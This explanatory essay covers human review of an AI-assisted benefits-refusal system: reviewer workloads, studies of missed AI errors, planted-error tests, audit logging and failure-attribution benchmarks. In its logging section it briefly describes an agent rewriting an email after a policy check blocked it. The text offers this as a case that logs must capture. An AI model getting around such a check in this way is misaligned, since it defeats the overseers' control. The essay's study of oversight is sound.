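### How many minutes each case gets

The four caseworkers each work 420 minutes a day, or 1,680 in total. With 200 refusals to review, they have 8.4 minutes for each. If the city took over the claims of several neighbouring towns and refusals rose to 800, the same four caseworkers would have 2.1 minutes for each.

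Whether 8.4 minutes is enough depends on what the review involves. Suppose a caseworker needs six minutes to open the scanned documents, compare the income with the payslip, look into the fraud score and read the draft. At 200 refusals a day, the team can review every file this way and still leave each caseworker two hours for telephone calls, breaks and difficult cases. At 800, the team can review only 280 files, even without breaks. Caseworkers sign the other 520 refusals without reviewing them, and those claimants' letters look the same as everyone else's.

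Automation makes this easy to overlook, because the software can handle four times as many claims without visible strain. One failure Reid and colleagues list for systems of AI agents is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. The city could limit each caseworker to 55 files a day, which guarantees an average of at least 7.6 minutes per file, and hold back any refusals beyond that. If the queue grew, managers would know they need more staff.

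### Why reviewers miss errors

More time helps only if reviewers spend it on the right things, and experiments suggest they often don't. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still gave the correct grade only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when it was right.

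Reviewers can also work hard and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people as each did six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a fault that the check missed in the remaining two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

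Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 faults they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In 65 of these 71 failures, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases the participant tested for something that could plausibly go wrong in that task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the fault. Participants still did not recognise what the evidence meant in five cases, and in four they recognised the fault but failed to repair it.

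One of the tasks shows how specific a useful check has to be. The agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge did not expose the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't. In the benefits office, comparing the income with the payslip can reveal a misreading, unlike the generic check of comparing the draft with the screen.

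Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a fault takes time, so this does not prove that those who missed it would have found it with more time. Python beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. A benefits office should therefore probably choose reviewers more for their knowledge of benefit law than for their experience with AI.

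The experiment also gives some idea of how long the warning from a visible failure lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, so the researchers call the result suggestive. The share of silent faults that participants fixed also rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw their results for the first three tasks, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

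### Whether a clearer screen helps

If reviewers look in the wrong place, a better display might direct them to the right one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies of 12 people each. The participants, all employees of a large technology company, reviewed the work of an agent that browses the web.

In the first study, the agent showed its steps in the usual way, as a long list with summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent failed to find the price for a young person and estimated it instead. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

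The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed from one summary to another, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

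For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

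With so few participants, the gain in accuracy is too small to mean much. The rise in misplaced confidence was larger, though also uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the interface may have contributed to it by showing a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong.

A tick beside "income extracted" could similarly make a caseworker more certain of the 1,900 figure. If the city buys a new screen, it should test how many errors caseworkers catch with it, because they might well work faster and like it better without becoming more accurate.

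People in a laboratory also know that someone is studying them. In ordinary work, reviewers develop shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) explored these in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* by interviewing 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some relied on a quick look to find problems. When they did not know a subject well enough to judge the agent's work, they tended to trust it.

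Interviews cannot show how many errors these habits let through. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the habits a necessary adaptation to having more work than anyone could review completely, not a sign of laziness. They also found that much oversight happens before the agent starts. Developers restricted what it could do, agreed on a plan with it and broke the work into small parts they could check separately. The city could do something similar by making the drafting agent put each fact on its own line, with a link to the original document.

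### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The city can measure how well its caseworkers review. Staff from outside the team prepare files with known errors, mix them in with the real ones and count how many errors the caseworkers catch. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call such errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

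Suppose the city plants 50 errors over a month and caseworkers catch 30, or 60 per cent. With so few files, luck plays a large part. If p is the share caught and n the number planted, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. Halving its width would take four times as many planted errors.

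If 6 per cent of the 200 refusals proposed each day are wrong, there are 12 wrong refusals a day. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, caseworkers would stop about seven and sign about five. Given the interval, they could sign anywhere from about three to more than six.

The total can also be much higher than the catch rate for the errors that matter most. Suppose the draft contradicts the figure on the screen in 20 of the planted files, while in the other 30 the two agree and only the payslip shows a different income. Caseworkers might catch all of the first 20 and 10 of the other 30. The overall rate is still 60 per cent, but the rate for errors like the one in the housing claimant's file is 33 per cent.

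A fair test needs some precautions:

- The planted files should look like real ones, and the testers must withdraw them before any letter goes out.
- There should be few enough of them that staff do not start expecting one in every batch. Fifty in a month would be about one file in 80.
- The testers should also count the correct refusals that caseworkers overturn, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

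Fifty errors are too few to compare individual caseworkers reliably, because each would receive only 12 or 13. For a caseworker who caught 60 per cent, the confidence interval would run from roughly 33 to 87 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better. The city should use the results to decide how many files to give the team and what to show on the screen.

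### When reviewing wears down the reviewer

A caseworker who passes such a test this year may do worse in three years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are for the rare times it fails.

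People who use AI agents are usually trying to finish their own work while approving the agent's steps, and they stop paying close attention after many requests. Companies may also train agents on these approvals, with hasty ones counted as successes. The training can then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage more hasty approvals.

Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose concern the organisation more than the software. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the machine's, take compulsory breaks, switch between tasks and regularly do the work unaided. Managers should drop targets for the number of files processed, and no one should review an output they benefit from. In the housing case, each caseworker could decide two claims a day from the original documents alone. At 25 minutes a claim, this would take 200 of the team's 1,680 minutes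 and cut the time for each refusal from 8.4 minutes to 7.4.

People may adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves its user to evaluate the results, whereas an agent takes actions its user has to authorise. They accept that better tools would help but doubt that tools alone can prevent fatigue, and the experiment with the new interface gives their view some support.

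Mitchell and colleagues argue more persuasively that the danger exists than they do about its size. Some of the evidence comes from early research on other activities, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Nobody knows how quickly caseworkers lose the ability to assess a claim unaided. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their remedies together, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

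### Green's case against oversight rules

Supporting reviewers makes sense only if human review is worth keeping. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Officials gain a false sense of security, and they and their suppliers can blame junior staff, who become the moral crumple zone.

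Governments offer similar reassurance about far graver decisions. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than a ban on algorithms or the removal of human reviewers. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision, with evidence that any planned human review works. It would then have to let the public examine this justification and get democratic approval for it before using the algorithm. Green thinks the government should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a reviewer.

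This is a strong objection to refusals that rest only on a high fraud score. A caseworker with unlimited time could confirm that the score was high and belonged to the right claimant, and would then have to sign the refusal. Checking individual files cannot settle whether the city should use the score this way, which is a question for the city council.

The objection is weaker where the rule is sound but the facts are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of misread incomes are unreliable, but they still prevent several wrongful refusals a day. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green's work and conclude that overseers need much more support. Article 26 also addresses part of the criticism, at least on paper, by requiring deployers to provide competent people and give them authority.

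Public approval can also fail, since councillors may know little about fraud models and have a budget to balance. Still, the city could easily use planted errors to provide the evidence Green demands. If caseworkers caught only a third of misread incomes in a test, the city could tell the council before the system goes live, and the council could decide whether that is good enough.

### Robodebt

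In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed the human check, and the wider institutions failed too. From 2015 to 2019, the department that paid welfare benefits compared the income recipients had reported to it with their annual earnings in tax office records. If the figures did not match, it could demand money back.

Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax data covered a whole year. When people did not supply other evidence, the system spread their annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. A person might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging would assign them 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, so the system would treat them as having unreported income and calculate a debt.

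Previously, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. The new scheme largely removed this step and left recipients to prove that the calculation was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. A human check would have caught many of the false debts if staff had obtained the payslips, but not if they had merely confirmed the averaged figure.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that it had been neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with social security law, but the proposal to cabinet left out their warning. Some frontline staff later objected, but the scheme continued. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

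The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. It had collected about A$751 million. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Holding individuals to account has taken much longer. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

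Robodebt supports both sides of the argument over Green. Removing the people who checked the facts did great harm, so human review can be worth having. But the central fault was an unlawful method, and only someone with the power to stop the whole scheme could correct it.

### Four ways to use the same hours

People should not spend their limited time on checks that software can do. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed agent runs and estimated that human review could have reached 31 of them, but did not consider it the most direct control for any of them. The city should therefore have a second program read the income from each payslip and hold back any claim where the two readings differ. The city then has to decide how to use its caseworkers' 1,680 minutes.

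The city currently has caseworkers approve each case. The great advantage of this is that a person sees every refusal before anyone loses money. It also fits the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It works best when decisions are serious and few. The review is failing if caseworkers overturn far fewer refusals than expected from the tests. If about 12 refusals a day are wrong and the team overturns one, it is approving most cases as a formality.

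Reviewing by risk gives caseworkers more time for the files most likely to be wrong. Suppose the city selects 50 refusals a day in which the document reader reported low confidence or the income differs sharply from that in the previous claim. Caseworkers could spend 20 minutes on each and still have about 4.5 minutes for each of the other 150. The confidence test might miss the claimant whose income was misread, but the jump from about 1,090 euros to 1,900 would stand out. The city should also examine a random sample of the other files to check that errors are less common there than in the selected ones.

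Sampling decisions afterwards allows a much more thorough review. A caseworker could spend half an hour on each of 20 signed refusals a day, reconstructing the claim from the documents and looking for patterns. This works well for finding a fault that affects many claims. But if 12 of the 200 refusals were wrong, the sample would contain only about one of them on average, and the other claimants would go without their benefit. Sampling therefore suits decisions that the city can reverse easily and without lasting harm. If the same error keeps turning up for months, staff are correcting individual files but nobody is repairing the component that causes it.

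The city can also keep some decisions for people from the start. Refusals that rest only on a high fraud score are obvious candidates, because they involve a judgment about someone's honesty. A caseworker would examine the evidence and write down a conclusion before seeing the score, which would also keep caseworkers practised at assessing claims. Human decisions can be slower and less consistent, and Green cites evidence that algorithms sometimes predict more accurately than public servants. The arrangement has failed if caseworkers still almost always agree with the score, or if a backlog leads managers to return these cases to the software.

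These approaches work better in combination. If 30 of the day's refusals rest on the fraud score alone, the city could divide its time like this:

| Files | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score alone, decided by a caseworker | 30 | 25 | 750 |
| Selected as high-risk | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| All other refusals, with a check of the payslip | 130 | 3 | 390 |
| Signed refusals, sampled afterwards | 5 | 28 | 140 |
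| **Total** | | | **1,680** |

This plan leaves no time in the working day for breaks or telephone calls, so the city would need a fifth caseworker. At 800 refusals a day, the three-minute payslip checks alone would take 2,400 minutes, and the city would have to hire more staff or issue fewer refusals.

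## Recording decisions and tracing what went wrong

Caseworkers will sign some wrongful refusals, however carefully the city plans its reviews. When a claimant appeals, perhaps months later, staff have to work out what happened from whatever the components recorded at the time. By then the supplier may have updated the document reader, and the caseworker is unlikely to remember one file among thousands.

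### What to record for each claim

The trace needs an entry for every component, with enough detail for an outsider to check it:

| Component | What it received | What it produced | Version | Acting for whom, with what permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The scanned payslip | 1,900 euros, and where on the page it found the figure | Software release | The IT team; may read scans |
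| Fraud score | The data the city sent | The score | Model version and date | The city, under contract; may use only that data |
| Refusal rule | Income and score | A proposed refusal | Wording in force that day | The head of benefits; may propose but not decide |
| Drafting agent | Income, score and the results of its own queries | The draft finding | Language model, instructions and tools | The benefits office; may read records and write drafts |
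| Caseworker | The screen as it appeared, and any documents opened | A signature | Office guidance in force | The head of benefits; may sign or overturn |

Recording each system's inputs matters as much as recording its outputs. Without a copy of what the city sent to the fraud-score company, nobody can tell whether the score depended on the misread income.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that a log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, an entry might show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the answer. Logs also tend to omit failed attempts. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy.

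One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the city requires caseworkers to open the payslip before signing, but the logs don't record which documents they opened, nobody can establish whether a caseworker obeyed, no matter how many other entries the logs contain.

Some of the most useful records are made outside the software. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records that come from a system, such as logs, and records about it, such as risk assessments, test results and training manuals. The trace can show that nobody compared the income with the payslip. To find out why, an investigator would need the minutes of the meeting where the city decided to buy the document reader.

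### Tying each agent to a principal

An agent can act under someone else's authority and pass work on, so its records need to show who delegated what to whom. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that hands a task to another, which uses an outside company's add-on to call a data service that returns sensitive data. The log shows which agent made the call, but not which agent set the task or how the add-on was chosen. An investigator would therefore start with the wrong agent and might never trace the problem any further.

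The city can avoid this by giving each agent its own account instead of a shared one. Each account should name the principal, the permitted tasks and an expiry date. Every request should also carry the claim number and the identity of whoever asked for it. Some researchers have proposed digitally signed tokens for this purpose. Nian and colleagues note that these tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, so the city would still need a log of what the agent did next.

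There are two proposed measures of how well a system keeps track of delegation. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chains the auditor recovers.

Suppose the drafting agent makes five queries for a claim, and each full chain has four members: the manager who started the day's batch, the agent, its search tool and the benefits database. The log records all four members for four of the queries, but only the tool and the database for the fifth. Completeness is 4/5, or 80 per cent. Depth is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 5, or 3.6.

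Completeness is more useful than depth. A depth of 3.6 is poor if every chain has ten members but excellent if most have three, and Nian and colleagues treat depth only as a diagnostic. Even high completeness can mislead, because a broken chain may belong to the query that went wrong. The city should therefore report completeness separately for refusals that claimants later overturn.

### The AI Act's logging duties

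Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

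The Act specifies log contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodily features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The provider of a benefits system has to work out what a useful log contains.

These duties apply to each high-risk system, not to the whole decision chain. Article 12 doesn't require the fraud-score company and the city to use the same claim number, so two complete logs could still be hard to join. The refusal rule probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, because people wrote it and the software only applies it. Six months is also a short time to keep logs of a decision that might reach a court. The city should log every component, whether or not the Act covers it, and keep the logs until the time for appeals has passed.

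### Protecting the record, and the people in it

A record is weak evidence if one side in a dispute could have edited it. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it |
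| 3 | Digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without trusting the organisation that keeps it |

Reaching the highest level need not slow an agent much. In one test that Nian and colleagues report, a program checked each of an agent's actions in advance and wrote a signed record of it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while the language model itself takes seconds.

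If the logs are lost, it may still be possible to tell from the agents' text which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each agent's writing a hidden statistical pattern. An auditor with the key could attribute 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, and accuracy at naming the agent was only 21 to 24 per cent.

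More recording also has drawbacks. A benefits office's log fills up with claimants' payslips and data on how staff work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that some employees resist record-keeping that employers introduce for accountability. They argue that organisations rearrange work to make it recordable, and that people then change how they work to suit what is recorded. For example, if the log records how long a payslip is open, a busy caseworker may open it and read something else. The city should record whether caseworkers open a payslip, but rely on planted errors to find out whether they read it.

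### Which error caused the refusal

Suppose the trace shows that the claimant's fraud score was also wrongly high. Because either ground is enough for refusal under the rule, the refusal required the caseworker's signature and at least one of the two data errors.

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the city corrects only the income or only the score, the rule still proposes refusal because of the other figure. So only the signature counts as a cause under this test, and neither error does, although the claimant would have received the benefit if both figures had been right.

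Legal scholars address this with a test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The misread income and the signature together are enough for a refusal, but the signature alone is not, so the misread income is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the fraud score. The test therefore counts the misread income, the fraud score and the signature as causes, but it does not rank them.

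Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to do so in 2004. They count the smallest number of other things, *k*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is then:

1 / (*k* + 1)

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any single vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a degree of 1. In the housing case, the refusal would depend on the income only after someone corrected the fraud score, so *k* is 1 and the income's degree is 1/2. The fraud score's degree is 1/2 for the same reason. The signature was decisive as things stood, so *k* is 0 and its degree is 1. The degrees add up to 2 because they are not shares of a fixed total.

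Shapley values, which come from game theory, do divide up a fixed total. They are calculated by adding the three factors one at a time, in every possible order, and noting which one completes the refusal. In four of the six orders, at least one data error comes before the signature, so the signature completes the refusal. In the other two, the signature comes first and the next data error completes it. The signature's share is therefore 4/6, and each data error gets 1/6.

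| | Cause under the but-for test? | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread income | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Wrong fraud score | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Caseworker's signature | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

An investigator can obtain these results by rerunning the claim with different combinations of corrections. Correcting one figure at a time would miss both data errors, so the investigator also has to correct the figures together. Three factors have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

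The city can rerun its own document reader and rule, but it needs the fraud-score company to rerun the score. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service system, gives a sensible procedure for such cases. For each confirmed failure, investigators collect the full trace, the instructions in force and any recent changes to them. Where possible, they then replay the case, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If no single cause emerges, they leave the case labelled "multi-cause or unknown". A recent software update does not by itself show that the updated component caused the failure.

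### Why a causal share is not a measure of blame

The caseworker gets the highest figure on both numerical measures, though they may know less than anyone else about how the document reader and the fraud model go wrong. Whenever every refusal needs one person's approval, that person's figure can never be lower than anyone else's, whatever they knew. An organisation that treated these figures as shares of blame would turn the last person to sign off into a moral crumple zone.

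The figures also depend on whom the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds the head of benefits, whose approval of the rule was necessary for the refusal. The caseworker's Shapley share drops from 2/3 to 5/12, even though the caseworker did nothing differently. The head of benefits also gets 5/12, and each data error gets 1/12.

A better calculation would allow for what each party could have prevented. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two self-driving cars that collide at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If both had braked, one would have stopped with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.4. To calculate Shapley values, Mu and Najib assume that any car not yet added to the calculation takes the action most likely to avoid the crash. The car with better brakes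 gets a responsibility score of 0.64 and the other gets 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

The caseworker's share also depends on how often a diligent review would have stopped a refusal like this one. It might have done so only a third of the time, because the screen and the draft agreed. In that case, the caseworker's share falls from 0.67 to 0.22, and each data error's share rises from 0.17 to 0.39. The city could estimate this rate from the planted errors it uses to test its reviewers.

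This still does not account for what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. A caseworker who knows that 6 per cent of proposed refusals are wrong, but cannot tell which, has an expected responsibility of 0.06 for this refusal. That low figure does not fully excuse the caseworker, because someone who signs 50 such files a day should expect about three to be wrong. But whoever installed the document reader could have arranged a check on every income.

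Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility. Blame also depends on whose job it was to prevent the error and whether they had the time and authority to do it, and the formulas include neither factor. Causal measures are most useful for deciding what to repair. In this case, they show that the claimant would still not have received the benefit if only the document reader had been fixed.

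### How well software finds the faulty step

A team of AI agents can take more than a hundred steps on one task, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, the process of identifying which component and which step caused a wrong outcome. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for it, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from a hand-built one. A language model reads each log and identifies the agent and the step at fault. According to *AUDITA*, the best methods at first found the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in 14.2 per cent.

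Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argued that part of the difficulty lay in the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, and in at least 21 per cent of its cases they found that a developer could not reliably identify the cause. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, with every agent's inputs, outputs and tool use. It also includes metadata, such as each agent's instructions and the design of the system, and the software needed to rerun each case. They then removed information to measure its value:

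| What the investigating model had | Found the agent | Found the step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without either | 54% | 17% |

Keeping the inputs and metadata helped far more in finding the faulty step than being able to rerun the system. This helps the city, because storage is cheap and reruns need the suppliers' cooperation. In these tests the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it used the full trace to identify the right agent in 59.1 per cent of cases and the right step in 26.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues tried five models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did better than the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

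Several papers from autumn 2026 report higher scores. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 and 5. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, for the task. They compared it with much larger models from DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Qwen. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The highest scores in these papers were:

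| Benchmark | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Who&When, generated teams | 68.3% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 54.0% (Jev) |
| TraceElephant | 70.8% (trained Qwen3.5-9B) | 38.4% (Qwen3.5-9B, trained by another method) |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the hand-built team are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested only 28 of its logs, so one log changes a score by 3.6 points. Older models can also do well with a better method. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o traced how errors spread through a run and found the faulty step in 32.8 per cent of the hand-built team's failures and 50.0 per cent of the others. *RecordRoute* (2026), which learns from labelled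 failures, found the faulty step 27.1 per cent of the time on TraceElephant.

Faults that researchers plant are much easier to find than those that occur naturally. On one set of planted faults, Guo and colleagues identified the faulty step 80.9 per cent of the time. Before testing, they removed a clue that had revealed the step in the original logs of 636 of the 811 runs. A supplier that advertises 80 per cent accuracy may have measured it on planted faults.

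Guo and colleagues' method also helps explain where errors enter. In one example, a program correctly works out that the birthplaces of US presidents furthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A diagram of which agents passed information to which would not reveal this error, because the information came from the right place. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether each agent faithfully used what it received. On their largest set of planted faults, the check flagged 70 per cent of the handoffs it examined that led into the faulty step, compared with 4 per cent of those leading into earlier steps.

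A model's internal activity may also contain information about errors that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, like those of Gorbett and colleagues, on the internal activity of seven small open models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, a probe found the faulty step in 47.6 per cent of the generated teams' failures, while the best of three ways of asking the model found it in 14.3 per cent. A city that rents its language model cannot use this approach, because the AI company does not give customers access to the model's internal activity.

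With natural failures, the software still identifies the wrong step about half the time or more. That is accurate enough to suggest where an investigator should look first, but not to decide whom to discipline. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 of their failed runs cost only about 1.90 dollars.

### When experts disagree about the cause

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers that the benchmark counts as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, MP-Bench, built from 289 logs. Three screened experts each independently reviewed every log, marked the steps that led to failure and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web before writing any code, while another would accept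 either order.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understate what models can do because they accept only one answer. When they asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the causes the experts had identified and gave similar reasons. They are right to object to single answers, but asking repeatedly and accepting a match with any of three experts also makes the test easier. If a model lists four plausible causes, the city still doesn't know which one to fix. Ranking steps by how many experts marked them, as MP-Bench does, is a practical compromise.

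Benchmarks can also give different results because they use different rules. Who&When uses a but-for test, in which the faulty step is the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the run. For the refusal with two data errors, that would be only the signature. In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues add that a later agent is responsible if its job was to catch a mistake and it missed it. For the original refusal, in which only the income was wrong, the document reader would be at fault under Who&When's rule and the caseworker under TraceElephant's. The experts can agree on every fact and still reach different answers because they have not agreed on the purpose of a caseworker's review.

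### What Audita certifies

*AUDITA* describes a system that tries to handle disputed records and multiple causes together. Each agent digitally signs every message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. A recorder seals the messages in batches so that anyone can detect a later change. After an incident, the software discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome and grades the rest by a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure. It then reruns the incident to check whether removing each supposed cause would have prevented the harm or made it less likely.

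The software reports on each party under four headings from negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. A party can therefore be a cause without being at fault, or break a rule without affecting the outcome. The caseworker's signature would count as a cause of the refusal, but it would be a breach only if the city had registered a duty that the caseworker broke, such as a duty to open the payslip before signing. In one test, changing only the registered duties reversed the finding of fault in 69.8 per cent of cases.

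The system can certify who sent each message, in what order, and whether any are missing. *AUDITA* also proves that, with such a record, a party that kept to its registered duties can never be found at fault, even if dishonest insiders arrange events to make it a genuine cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks of this kind, the insiders made the targeted party a cause every time, but it was never found at fault. If someone deletes a message, the gap remains visible and the range of possible verdicts widens.

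In another test, which used 300 simulated accidents for which no one was responsible, the system blamed nobody. Language models acting as judges named a culprit in every run, even though they were allowed to answer "none". An organisation that asks a language model who caused a failure is therefore likely to get a name even when no one is responsible.

*AUDITA* is clear about where the evidence runs out:

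- **Honest mistakes.** No standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who kept to their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. To know that 1,900 was wrong, an auditor has to read the payslip, which means doing the document reader's job again.
- **Influence outside the record.** When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the record, about 0.16 of the responsibility became invisible. The system did not shift it onto anyone else.
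- **Components that nobody can rerun exactly.** The rerun is exact only with a fixed version of every model. If another company runs the model, repeated reruns give only a statistical estimate. The city's fraud score and language model both have this problem.
- **Logs without reruns.** On the Who&When logs, a reduced version of the system found the agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, slightly worse than the language-model judges.

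All the evidence comes from simulated incidents and test pipelines, and no one has yet used the system in a real dispute. It also requires every party to sign its messages, and the AI company that supplies the language model would probably refuse to do that for one city.

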